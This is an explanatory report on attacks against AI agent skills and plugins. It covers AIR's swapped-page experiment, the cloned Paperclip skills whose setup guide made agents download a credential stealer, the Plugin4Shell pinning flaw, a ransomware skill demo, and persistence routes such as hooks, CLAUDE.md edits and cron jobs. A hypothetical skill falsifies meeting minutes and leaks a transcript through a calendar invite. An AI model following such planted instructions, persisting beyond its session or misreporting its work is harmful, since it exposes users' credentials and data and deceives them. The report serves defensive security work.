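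The Hacker News lists Nvidia's scanner among those that passed `brand-landingpage`. Perhaps the two skills differed in a relevant way, or AIR counted a result with warnings as a pass.

Scanners can flag that a skill depends on an outside page. Snyk's *stitch-design* (2026), an audit of another skill that uses Stitch, gives a medium-severity warning about a "runtime URL that controls agent". Users can learn from this warning that someone else can change the agent's instructions, but no scan can determine what the page will contain next month.

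AIR is the only source for the claims that the skill reached 26,000 agents and that some of them ran on corporate accounts. It counted agents by the email addresses the script sent back. The Hacker News treats both claims as unconfirmed and notes that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace, which AIR promoted in the report that made these claims.

The public install counter on skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) shows 39,900 installs. If every agent that AIR reached had come through skills.sh, about 65% of those installs would have led to someone using the skill and the agent running the script. That seems high, but people could also have installed the skill directly from GitHub, so the counter can't confirm or rule out the number of agents AIR reached.

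The method would work just as well if the true number were 260. The method also has some independent support, because three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh.

### Testing on real users

AIR's best defence is that a laboratory test could not have shown everything it learned from using a real repository and real users. Maintainers accepted the skill, an advertisement brought in people who don't normally read code, and their agents followed the replaced page. The script took only an email address, although it could have taken passwords.

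But the users had agreed to use a design tool, not to take part in an experiment. AIR had their agents run a script the users didn't know about and collected the users' personal data. AIR says some of the agents had access to company systems. AIR could have counted agents without email addresses by generating a random number on each machine. It could also have used its own computers to show that a page can change after a clean scan. The Hacker News doesn't mention consent or any notice to users afterwards.

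The skill also remained available with AIR's address in it. If AIR lets the domain lapse, whoever registers it next can decide what those agents read. Submitting a harmless skill to test whether reviewers and scanners would catch it seems defensible, provided AIR told the maintainers promptly, but running the script on strangers' machines is much harder to justify.

### The cloned skills on skills.sh

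On 2 July, ten days after AIR's report, an attacker began a campaign by copying the entire public repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a nearly identical name. The copy included the skills Paperclip's developers supply with the tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs what followed.

The skills first appeared in skills.sh's records on 5 July, when they were still exact copies of the originals. One already had 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker put the same malicious setup guide in seven places in the repository. That day the family ranked eighth on skills.sh's list of trending skills.

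The guide presented the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version. It also told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts, databases and code repositories, and sent the attacker whatever it found.

A reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed the harmful command. The main files described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing. Other skills in the family referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the guide. Because skills load in stages, the attacker could keep the command out of the files that people were most likely to read.

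The same attacker published two Python packages on PyPI in July with a similar password stealer. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became harmful, until Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August while testing a large batch of skills. PyPI packages contain code, and developers have spent years improving the automated tools that check it. The attack in the skills was a command in a setup guide, and legitimate setup guides also contain commands.

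### Installs, stars and scores

By 2 August, the install counters for the cloned skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected and notes that skills.sh counts installs, not users.

The total of 1.7 million seems to count many installs several times. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and six skills together had 46,600, so all six had nearly the same number, as they would if most people installed the whole family at once. By August, several individual skills had close to 300,000 installs each. The total is about six times that, so it could represent fewer than 300,000 installs of the family.

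Even those wouldn't represent 300,000 people, because one person may install a skill on several computers, and companies' automated build systems may install it again on every run. Attackers can also inflate the counters, as they did on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign.

Installing a skill didn't steal anything by itself. Copies from before 11 July had no malicious setup guide, and later copies did harm only if the agent followed the guide or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. The number of victims could still be large. At a hypothetical rate of one theft per hundred installs, 300,000 installs would have led to 3,000 thefts.

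GitHub stars are even weaker evidence. The skills.sh page for `brand-landingpage` shows 42,300 stars, but that count is for the whole repository, which had about 36,000 before it included AIR's skill. The people who gave those earlier stars couldn't have been judging the skill.

Tessl, another skill registry, gave `brand-landingpage` 19 out of 20 points and passed it on all 16 structure checks. The score, which measures how clearly an author describes a skill, is probably fair because the skill was well written, but it doesn't measure the author's honesty.

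A long record of use is some evidence that a skill is safe, because more people have had time to notice a problem. But the cloned skills had been on skills.sh for less than a week when the attacker changed them. Their early installs helped them reach the trending list, where more people would find them.

### Why removal did not clean users' machines

Vercel (the cloud company that runs skills.sh) and Microsoft (which owns GitHub) removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. This stopped new installs from those sources but did not delete copies already on users' computers. Other repositories and skill directories may have copied the instructions. Any remaining copy could still send an agent to the attacker's server if the server was running.

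Deleting the skill doesn't undo a theft. Zenity Labs advises users to treat the agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran, and to replace any keys it could have reached if they can't rule that out.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes another skill Zenity found, which contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the skill would reinstall itself if deleted. Zenity sells security for agents, but the two removals within 12 hours suggest that Vercel and Microsoft took its evidence seriously.

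### Changed files and changed pages

Suppose a company had approved both skills while they were harmless and recorded a hash of each skill's files. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| Skill | Hash at approval | What changed | New hash | What the product does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip clone | `7c41` | The attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skill's folder | `e90b` | Refuses the new version, because the hashes differ |
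| `brand-landingpage` | `52da` | AIR replaced the page that the skill links to | `52da` | Loads the skill, and the agent reads the new page |

The package's hash covered a file containing the address of AIR's page, but not the page itself, so AIR could rewrite the page completely without changing the hash.

Pinning the clones would have worked only for companies that approved them before 11 July and used a product that checks pinned versions. Some coding agents failed to do this check. A company that first installed the clones on 15 July would have pinned the malicious version. That company needed to review the setup guide as well as SKILL.md.

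The choice of files to hash also matters. On 6 July, five days before changing the skills, the attacker added malicious code to the copy of the Paperclip program in the same repository. A hash of the whole repository would have changed that day, but a hash of only the skill folders would not.

The malicious clones' setup guide also fetched its program from the attacker's server on each run, so the attacker could replace the program without changing the skill again. If a company had missed the malicious guide in its review, checking the skill's hash would not have revealed a new program.

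Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, apparently for later attacks, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. A scanner will find nothing wrong with an empty package, so a registry has to check it again when someone adds content.

Rechecking a linked page is less reliable, because whoever runs the server can send one page to the scanner and another to the agents. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

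### Copying the documents or blocking the address

One remedy is to copy the outside documents into the package. `brand-landingpage` already had a folder of reference files, and a reviewer could have required AIR to put the Stitch documentation there and remove the link. The reviewer would then have read the same text as the agent, and any later edit would have changed the hash. The page was genuine when it was reviewed, so the copy would have been too.

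The main drawback of copying documentation is that the copy goes out of date. This was the reason stated in AIR's skill for reading the live page, and it is a good one for a new SDK. Somebody would have to update the copy and review each new version. Copying the documentation also doesn't control which version of the SDK the agent installs, so the skill would have to name an exact one. Some skills, such as one that looks up today's prices, can't work from a copy.

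The other remedy is an allowlist, which the company can set in the agent's permissions to block every network address not on it. The agent then could not have opened AIR's page until someone had approved the domain. That person would have had a reason to ask who owned it, which neither the skill's reviewers nor its users seem to have done. But the name looked plausible enough to pass an automated audit, and a busy administrator might have approved it too.

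Once the domain was on the list, the block would have done little, because AIR could have replaced the page as before, put the script on the same domain and received the email addresses there.

A block would have worked better against the clones, because few companies would have had a reason to allowlist the attacker's server, which supplied the password stealer and received the stolen keys. The agent could probably still have downloaded the attacker's copy of Paperclip from GitHub, which most programmers' agents need. The block would also have stopped the malicious code in that copy, which relied on the same server, but an attacker who expected such a block could try to send the stolen keys through GitHub instead.

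## Plugin4Shell: coding agents that did not check pinned versions

Pinning a plugin to an approved version protects a company only if the agent installs that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR, the security company that ran the `brand-landingpage` experiment, disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four popular coding agents requested the pinned version without checking that they had received it. The four were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

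### What a pin promises

Developers usually keep a plugin in a repository managed with Git, a program that records each saved version of a project as a commit. A 40-character hash identifies the exact contents of each commit. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue that lists the repository from which the agent downloads each plugin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that an entry can also specify one commit by its hash.

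A reviewer reads the plugin at that commit, and the marketplace records the hash. The author can keep editing the plugin, but agents should install only the reviewed files until the marketplace records a new hash. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for Copilot likewise describes a pinned installation as unaffected by later changes in the repository's branches, the named lines of development where authors add commits.

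Pinning matters most when a repository's author turns hostile or someone steals the author's password. Either person can then publish anything, but with a working pin the agent installs the reviewed commit or nothing.

### The missing check

Git lets people request a version by its hash or by a name, and some servers allow names that look like hashes. A request for a pinned commit can therefore return different code. The agents reported a successful installation at the pinned commit without checking which commit Git had returned. Gemini CLI requested the commit in a different way, which had a separate weakness, but it also lacked this check.

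The fix takes one line of code, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). After downloading a plugin, the agent checks the hash of the commit in the plugin's folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin. This works for all four agents because the check doesn't depend on how the wrong code got there.

### Which plugins were exposed

An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository. For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the repository also had to be on a server that accepts names resembling hashes. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. GitHub's rule did not protect Gemini CLI users.

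AIR says the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable". Far fewer were probably at risk at any one time, because most users of the first three agents were vulnerable only if they had a pinned plugin from a server other than GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found that GitHub hosts most public skills, and the same is probably true of plugins.

Automatic updates extended the risk to plugins that people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the unchecked request. An attacker would have had to wait for the marketplace to move the pin to a new version, which happens whenever it approves an ordinary update. The attacker could then have substituted other code on every machine that had the plugin, without any action by the users, which is why AIR calls the flaw "zero-click".

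Turning off automatic updates would have limited the risk to when a user installed or updated a plugin by hand. It would also have delayed security fixes for legitimate plugins, so it was a poor substitute for the missing check.

AIR argues that no marketplace could fully fix the problem, because the agent interprets the pin on the user's machine. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on servers that reject hash-like names, which in practice means GitHub, but that would exclude other servers the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI.

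"A flaw no marketplace can fix" is probably too strong. The claim holds for a marketplace that only lists other people's repositories, but a marketplace could instead serve its own copy of each reviewed plugin. Someone who took over the original repository would not control that copy, so even an agent that does not check the pinned version should receive the right files. This may be why AIR can say that companies using its own products, Air Marketplace and Air Filter, were not affected. AIR benefits commercially if companies conclude that open marketplaces are unsafe.

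### How the vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working demonstrations against all four agents and told the vendors in June.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. Digital Matters found nine release notes for that version, on topics such as scrolling and dropped connections, but none about the pinned-version check. Announcing the fix in June could have led attackers to the flaw while the other three agents still had it. That possible reason for silence mostly disappeared when AIR published its findings. A company that chooses updates by reading release notes could still be running an older version.

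OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August. OpenAI's public changelog includes the entry "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" (SHA is the type of hash Git uses). The entry is useful evidence from OpenAI itself, rather than from AIR, that the check had been missing.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not fixed Copilot when AIR published. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's defence that its platform blocks names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Both statements are true, so a user who installs a pinned plugin from Bitbucket is unprotected. AIR has the better argument as long as Copilot accepts such plugins, especially since the fix is small. Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages again on 27 September and found no sign of a fix.

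Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. In June, Google had begun moving consumer users to a newer agent, Antigravity, but any copy of Gemini CLI still in use remains exposed. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity does not have the pinning system that the attack relies on. Antigravity therefore can't have this flaw, but its users also lack the protection of a working pin unless Google has provided a substitute.

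Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE identifier, the number security tools use to track a known flaw. Without a CVE identifier, the security tools that many companies rely on to find outdated software may not flag an old copy of Claude Code or Codex, and administrators would have to check version numbers themselves.

Neither Help Net Security nor IlSoftware.it reports a real attack that used the flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because a victim's agent would have shown a normal installation. A company that used pinned plugins from servers other than GitHub could compare the installed files with the approved commits, since updating the agent doesn't show what it installed before.

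### Takeovers of skill repositories

AIR cites its earlier research on what it calls SkillJacking as evidence that attackers can get control of a repository. AIR says that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR does not name an attacker in its summary or explain how it counted the skills and agents. Help Net Security writes both that AIR "demonstrated" this kind of takeover and that it "found" skills that had been hijacked. It is therefore unclear whether criminals hijacked the 925 skills or AIR took them over itself as a demonstration.

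Holzbauer and colleagues provide independent evidence of the danger, but not of these numbers. Skills.sh and another registry, SkillsDirectory, list skills by their GitHub address, and their command-line tools download the files from there. If a developer changes their GitHub username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. Someone else may then be able to register the old username and create a new repository at the old address, which the registry still lists. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads.

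Holzbauer and colleagues registered the abandoned usernames to find out which skills could be taken over this way. They typed in the old repository names to see whether GitHub would accept them, but stopped before creating any repositories, so the redirects kept working. They found seven vulnerable repositories, which supplied 121 listed skills, and kept the usernames so that nobody else could use them. They reported the problem to the registries and advised them to distribute the skills directly, as ClawHub does.

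Half of the vulnerable skills for which skills.sh had download figures had been downloaded 25 times or fewer, although one had reached 2,032 downloads. AIR's figures work out at an average of about 145 agents per skill, but this can't be compared directly with the median number of downloads, because a few popular skills can pull an average far above the median. AIR's count of 925 skills is nearly eight times 121, which is not implausible. Holzbauer and colleagues had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars, and the registries have grown since they collected their data in March. But they showed only that strangers could take over these skills and found no evidence that anyone had, so the 134,000 agents remain AIR's own claim.

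AIR goes further and says that the whole attack, from taking over a repository to defeating the pin, is "proven end to end". The two parts fit together less well than this suggests, because the takeovers that Holzbauer and colleagues describe depend on GitHub usernames, and on GitHub the pinning flaw affected only Gemini CLI. To defeat a pin in Claude Code, an attacker would have had to take over a repository on another server by some other method.

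AIR also cites its `brand-landingpage` experiment, but that attack changed only an outside web page, which no pin covers.

Many skills are not pinned to a version. An attacker who takes over one of them only has to replace its files, and the next person to install it gets the new ones.

### When a plugin is pinned at all

AIR describes pinning as the industry's response to plugins that become harmful after review. A month earlier, Red Hat had written that updates to Claude Code plugins have "no version pinning, no content hash", and that reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is then on the repository's default branch.

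The two accounts describe different marketplace entries. Whoever maintains the marketplace decides whether to pin plugins. If an entry includes a commit hash, Claude Code is supposed to install that commit. Otherwise, it installs the latest version, as Red Hat says. Red Hat's description is therefore accurate for unpinned plugins but not for all Claude Code plugins. Anthropic had fixed the check on pinned commits two months before Red Hat's article appeared.

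| How the agent finds the plugin or skill | What it installs | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace entry with a commit hash | The reviewed commit, if the agent checks it | The marketplace, by recording a new hash |
| Marketplace entry without a hash | The latest version on the default branch | Anyone who can write to the repository |
| Reference to a tag, a label for a release | The release with that label | Anyone who can move the tag |
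| GitHub address listed on skills.sh | The files at that address | Anyone who controls the address |

A user gets pinning by default only from a marketplace that pins all its entries. Even then, when the marketplace approves an update and moves the pin, an agent with automatic updates installs the new version. The user is trusting the marketplace to review every later version as carefully as the first. A company that wants to approve updates itself needs its own catalogue and has to restrict its agents to it.

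For plugins without a hash, Red Hat recommends installing from a tag, so that users get a release the author chose to publish. This prevents accidental changes, but a tag is weaker than a hash because someone with enough repository access can move it to another commit. Red Hat warns of this and advises maintainers to protect their tags.

Pinning a plugin's version also does not protect against malicious files in the user's own project, which can make an unchanged plugin act against the user. Red Hat describes how Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from the project folder and passed their text to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who could add such a file to a repository could influence the agent of a Hookify user who opened that repository.

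Pluto Security tested five malicious rule files, disguised as ordinary project conventions, against Claude Opus 4.6. All five made the model leak environment variables and local secrets. Anthropic closed the report, saying that Hookify was working as designed because Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder and treats the instructions in a trusted folder as trusted.

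## Inherited permissions and per-skill limits in Claude Code and OpenClaw

A skill normally has the same access as the agent, so it can do more than the user meant to allow even if it hasn't changed since a reviewer approved it. Claude Code and OpenClaw both have settings that narrow this access, but few of those settings let a user limit one skill without limiting others.

### One approval, then ransomware

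*From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a test at Cato Networks, a network security company. Cherny copied Anthropic's public GIF Creator skill and added one function, `post_save`. The function downloaded a script from an outside address and ran it, though its name suggests that it puts a finishing touch on the saved image. It used common programming libraries and suppressed its own error messages.

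The script started MedusaLocker, real ransomware, which encrypted files in the test environment. Cherny had approved the skill once and saw no second prompt, even in the strictest mode, where Claude asks the user to approve new code before running it. The prompts showed the skill's main script, which looked harmless. According to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025), Claude also reviewed that code but could not see what the skill would download later. A programmer who read `post_save` closely could have noticed that it downloads and runs something, but could not have told from the code what that would be.

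Cato had reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October, two weeks after the launch of skills. Anthropic replied that skills are designed to execute code, that users see a warning first, and that "It is the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills." Cherny agrees that skills have to run code, but objects that one approval also lets the skill read and write files, download more code and open network connections without asking again. She called this a "consent gap", a term Li and colleagues later defined precisely.

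Anthropic's answer would be fair for an ordinary desktop program, which also doesn't ask before opening each file. But users see only a warning that Claude may use the skill's instructions, code or files. The warning doesn't list the addresses the skill will contact or the files it will change, so a user who approves a GIF maker can't tell that the approval also covers ransomware.

Cherny recommends running skills in an isolated environment, but she doesn't report repeating the attack in one. If the script had run inside Claude Code's sandbox as it worked in October 2026, the download would have needed approval for a new network address, and the ransomware could have encrypted only files in folders that sandboxed commands may write to.

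### Default permissions in the two products

Both products can restrict an agent tightly, but neither does so by default.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Rules and prompts, depending on the mode the user has chosen | Commands run on the user's machine without prompts by default |
| Sandbox | Off by default; covers shell commands only | Optional; can cover an agent's tools or the whole program |
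| Network access | In the sandbox, no address until someone approves it; web tools follow separate rules | Depends on the agent's tools; the messaging tool can reach other chats by default |
| Credentials | Sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user blocks them | The central program holds them; the sandbox refuses to mount common credential folders |
| Autonomous invocation | On by default; can be off for a single skill | On by default; can be off for a single skill |
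| What most limits apply to | A session, project or organisation | An agent |

OpenClaw designed its default for a single trusted operator and calls the lack of prompts intentional. That makes sense for commands the operator asked for, but less sense for a stranger's skill, which OpenClaw itself tells users to treat as untrusted code. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists OpenClaw skills' ability to run any code with the agent's permissions as a critical threat.

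The operating system enforces Claude Code's sandbox around commands and any programs they start, but Anthropic warns that the sandbox doesn't cover Claude's file and web tools. If a user blocks commands from reading a password file, Claude can still open the file with its own reading tool unless a permission rule forbids that too. A list of approved addresses for commands also doesn't limit the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a similar environment to put everything behind one boundary.

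Commands may also run outside the sandbox even when a user has turned it on. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows, and on other systems if the sandbox can't start, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside, but an administrator can turn these retries off.

By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hostile program can send out the keys it reads. Without file limits, it can get network access by changing other software on the machine.

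Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and a separate program on the user's machine replaces it with the real key when a request goes to an approved address. A hostile skill then can't copy a GitHub key, but it could still use the key on GitHub, for example to delete a repository.

OpenClaw sets limits for each agent. In OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, a personal agent has full access, a family agent can only read, and a public agent has no access to files or the shell. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can send text from one chat to a channel on another service, so blocking web access alone doesn't stop a hostile skill from sending data out.

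OpenClaw lets a user assign a key to one skill in the settings, but it puts the key into the main process on the user's machine for the whole turn (the agent's work on one message). Code from another skill that runs in that process during the same turn could presumably read it. Plugins run inside the Gateway, the central program that, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, holds the credentials and settings. A hostile plugin therefore starts with more access than a skill whose tools run in a sandbox.

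### What `allowed-tools` does

The name suggests a complete list of the tools a skill may use, and some teaching material treats it as one. CodeSignal's *Configuring Skills with Frontmatter*, a lesson for skill authors, recommends listing only reading and searching tools for a review skill so that it can't do anything else by accident.

Anthropic documents the opposite for Claude Code, where the field lets Claude use the listed tools without asking but doesn't restrict the others, which stay available under the user's normal rules. If `meeting-notes` listed only the reading tool, Claude could still run `clean.py`, perhaps after a prompt.

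The approval lasts until the user's next message. The skill's author writes the list of approved tools, so a hostile author can pre-approve the ones needed for an attack. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code applied the list in a project's skills only after the user had marked the folder as trusted. By October this condition was gone, and Anthropic advised people to check the list before running Claude Code in someone else's repository. An organisation can make Claude Code ignore the lists in project and personal skills.

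The `allowed-tools` field matters more because Claude Code can run a command before the model has read the skill. If a command in SKILL.md has an exclamation mark in front, Claude Code runs it and puts the output in the text that the model receives, so the model can't refuse to run it. Claude Code doesn't prompt the user either. It normally cancels the skill if no rule allows the command, but the skill's own `allowed-tools` list can supply that rule. A user's deny rule still takes priority, and the `disableSkillShellExecution` setting turns the feature off for third-party skills.

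Another field, `disallowed-tools`, does remove tools while a skill is active. It helps an honest author prevent mistakes, but a hostile author can leave it out. The restriction also ends at the user's next message, even though the skill's text stays in the conversation. Users can block tools in their own settings instead, but those rules apply to every skill.

Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a similar setting, a list of tools that applies to the whole agent. According to Anthropic, this list also only pre-approves tools. It becomes a strict allowlist if the developer combines it with `dontAsk` mode, which refuses everything not on the list. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the agent can use unlisted tools without approval.

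### What `disable-model-invocation` does

Setting this field to true turns off autonomous invocation for one skill. Claude Code leaves the skill's description out of the context, and the user starts the skill with a command. Anthropic says that if Claude tries to use the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the attempt and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way. The field also stops scheduled tasks from running the skill. OpenClaw has a field with the same name that also hides the skill from the model.

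A user can get the same result for someone else's skill without editing it by marking it `user-invocable-only` in Claude Code's settings, though this doesn't work for skills inside plugins. Copied prompts can also be risky, because a skill's slash command in the middle of a message gives Claude permission to run that skill.

The field doesn't change what a skill can do once it starts, so Cherny's ransomware skill would have been just as dangerous with the field set to true.

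### Four routes to persistence

A skill can keep affecting the agent by loading repeatedly, adding a hook, editing a file the agent reads at startup, or scheduling a job. Deleting the skill's folder reliably ends only some of these effects.

| Route | Example | After the user deletes the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated loading | A project skill named `verify`, which Claude Code runs before commits | Stops in new sessions |
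| Hook declared in the skill | A script that runs before each file edit | Ends with the session at the latest |
| Hook added to the agent's settings | The same script, in every session | Survives |
| Edited memory or instruction file | A line added to CLAUDE.md or SOUL.md | Survives |
| Scheduled job | A command that runs every hour | Survives |

Repeated loading is the easiest of these to stop. OpenClaw's `always` flag probably only skips the checks on a skill's requirements, and Anthropic's June list of skill settings has no such flag. But since version 2.1.286, Claude Code has instructed Claude to run a skill named `verify` or `simplify` before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The rule covers a project's own skills, so a skill in a hostile repository could run regularly because it has one of those names, even without a persuasive description.

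Deleting a skill doesn't remove its text from an open conversation. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps up to 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill even when it shortens a long conversation, so the user should start a new session after removing a suspicious skill. A skill that Claude Code copied from the user's online account will come back at the next sync if the user deletes only the local folder, so the user has to turn it off in the account.

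Hooks are more dangerous than instructions because Claude Code runs them even if the model would refuse to. They also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A hook declared in a skill becomes active when the agent first uses the skill and stops when the session ends. But if the skill writes a hook into Claude Code's settings file, later sessions will load it.

The sandbox blocks many of these changes. Anthropic lists paths that sandboxed commands can't write to, including shell startup files and Claude Code's settings, skills, hooks and scheduled tasks. The list doesn't include a CLAUDE.md file in the project folder, so a sandboxed command could presumably still add a line to it. The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude's file-editing tool.

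Once a skill has scheduled a job, the job can run without the skill being used again. OpenClaw has a built-in `cron` tool for creating these jobs, which it says keep running after the original chat ends. Some ClawHavoc skills used the computer's own scheduler instead. OpenClaw advises blocking `cron` for any agent that handles untrusted content, along with the tools for managing the Gateway and for starting or messaging other agents.

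Non-malicious skills can also leave behind jobs that keep running. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Docs* (2026) reviews a reference guide packaged as a skill. It found the guide safe to read but advised users to check what would persist before copying its commands for scheduled jobs and hooks.

### The `meeting-notes` skill with less access

Suppose an attacker has rewritten the `meeting-notes` skill. If a user runs it in OpenClaw with the default permissions, the agent can do nearly anything the user can. If the user instead runs it with OpenClaw's read-only profile, the agent can only read files, and only in the folder that holds the transcripts and the skill. It then has no tool that can use the network, although OpenClaw still has to send the conversation to the company that runs the model.

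| Hostile instruction | Full user permissions | Read access to one folder, no network |
|---|---|---|
| Send the transcript to an outside server | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read saved passwords elsewhere on the computer | Succeeds | Fails |
| Download and run ransomware | Succeeds | Fails |
| Add a line to the agent's startup instructions | Succeeds | Fails |
| Schedule a job for later | Succeeds | Fails |
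| Report a decision the meeting never made | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Add private details from another transcript in the folder | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ask the user to run a harmful command | Succeeds if the user agrees | Succeeds if the user agrees |

"Succeeds" applies only if the model follows the instruction, which it may not. The failures in the last column don't depend on the model, because the agent lacks the tool or access it would need.

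Limiting the skill's permissions doesn't prevent a falsified summary, because the skill has to be able to write summaries. The agent could write that the board accepted a supplier's offer when the board rejected it, using only the access it needs. Someone who was at the meeting would probably notice, but people often read minutes because they weren't there. The user could have the agent quote the transcript after each decision, which would make an invented decision easier to spot but wouldn't reveal an omitted one.

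Tighter limits can reduce the other remaining risks. If the folder held only Tuesday's transcript, the skill couldn't take private details from other meetings' transcripts there. The user still has to be suspicious of a summary that ends with a command to paste into the Terminal.

These limits make even a harmless skill less useful. The agent can't run `clean.py`, so the model has to ignore the timestamps itself. The agent also can't save `summary.md`, so the user has to copy the summary from the chat. Letting the agent write to an empty output folder would solve the second problem without giving it access to its own startup files.

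### Why it is hard to limit one skill

The `meeting-notes` example works because the agent has only one skill. Most agents have several, and a skill's text stays in the conversation after the agent has moved on to another. When the model then requests a tool call, the request depends on everything in its context. The request shows the platform which address the model is trying to contact, but not which skill's text led to it.

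A second invented skill, `calendar`, is not malicious and is allowed to contact the company's calendar server. The user asks for minutes of a meeting and an invitation to the next one, so the agent loads both skills. `meeting-notes` contains a hidden instruction to paste the whole transcript into the invitation and add an outside guest. The agent then makes an ordinary request to an approved server, and the attacker receives the transcript by email. `meeting-notes` had no network access of its own, but it could use the access that `calendar` needed.

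Let P₁ be the set of actions that `meeting-notes` may take and P₂ the set for `calendar`. The platform could allow every action in either set, P₁ ∪ P₂, but this permits the attack. Allowing only the actions in both sets, P₁ ∩ P₂, blocks the attack but also blocks the legitimate invitation, and each added skill further restricts what the agent can do.

The platform could instead apply only the permissions of the skill that the agent loaded last. This fails here because the agent loaded `calendar` last, but the harmful text is in the other skill. The platform also can't rely on asking the model which skill it is following, because a hostile skill can include instructions on what to answer.

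Claude Code's rules show how hard it is to tie permissions to a skill. A skill's `allowed-tools` field approves tools for Claude to use for the rest of the turn, and Anthropic's description doesn't limit that approval to actions the skill requested. If Claude loads two skills in one turn, it can probably use the second skill's approvals while following the first skill's instructions.

Keeping skills in separate contexts is more reliable. In Claude Code, the skill setting `context: fork` starts a subagent, a second agent that receives the skill's text but not the conversation. The skill's author can choose a subagent type that has only read-only tools. Because the subagent's context contains only one skill, the platform can attribute any tool request from the subagent to that skill.

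This separation has gaps. The skill's author chooses the setting, so users would have to add it to third-party skills themselves. Anthropic says that a subagent uses the same sandbox settings as the main session, so `meeting-notes` couldn't have its commands limited to fewer folders or addresses than `calendar`. The subagent's answer also goes back into the main conversation, where any hidden instructions in it could influence the main agent.

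OpenClaw comes closer to per-skill limits because each agent can have its own sandbox and tools. A user could create one agent for `meeting-notes` and another for `calendar`. With narrow session settings, a main agent can send a request to a chosen agent and receive the reply without being able to read that agent's other conversations. The user also has to change the defaults, which let agents message each other and let an unsandboxed agent read a sandboxed agent's sessions.

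Separate agents also take work to maintain, so someone with fifty skills won't want an agent for each. They could instead put the few untrusted skills in one read-only agent and keep keys and payment tools in another. Two hostile skills in the read-only agent could still interfere with each other, but neither could get more access than that agent has.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

A product can let a skill keep broad permissions and ask the user to approve each risky action. But frequent requests can lead to what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving.

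Sandboxing can reduce the number of permission prompts in Claude Code, because a command that can't do much harm doesn't need the user's approval. A guide from Inventive HQ reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The figure comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and doesn't measure how many attacks users caught. The remaining prompts should be more informative, since many concern a new network address or a command that needs to leave the sandbox.

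If a user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a network address, Claude Code continues to allow access to that address in future sessions. A rule that approves every use of `curl`, a common download program, also approves Claude's retries of failed `curl` commands outside the sandbox. A user who created the rule to avoid prompts may not realise this.

Even a fresh, attentive user would probably have approved the script in Cherny's prompts, because it looked harmless. A better prompt would have appeared when `post_save` tried to download its script, and named the address. Claude Code's sandbox can prompt the user at that point because it monitors the program as it runs.

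### Containment before detection

A sandbox needs only rules for which files and addresses a program may use, whereas a scanner has to recognise a harmful instruction however it is worded. Anthropic makes this argument for its own sandbox, whose boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". If the sandbox blocks the outside address, the ransomware download fails whether the instruction to fetch it was in SKILL.md, a bundled script or a web page that changed after review.

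If a scanner misses a hostile skill in OpenClaw's default setup, the skill gets access to nearly everything the user has. Containment limits the loss to what was inside the boundary. It is also less affected by how well the model resists attacks, which varied widely in tests with hostile skills.

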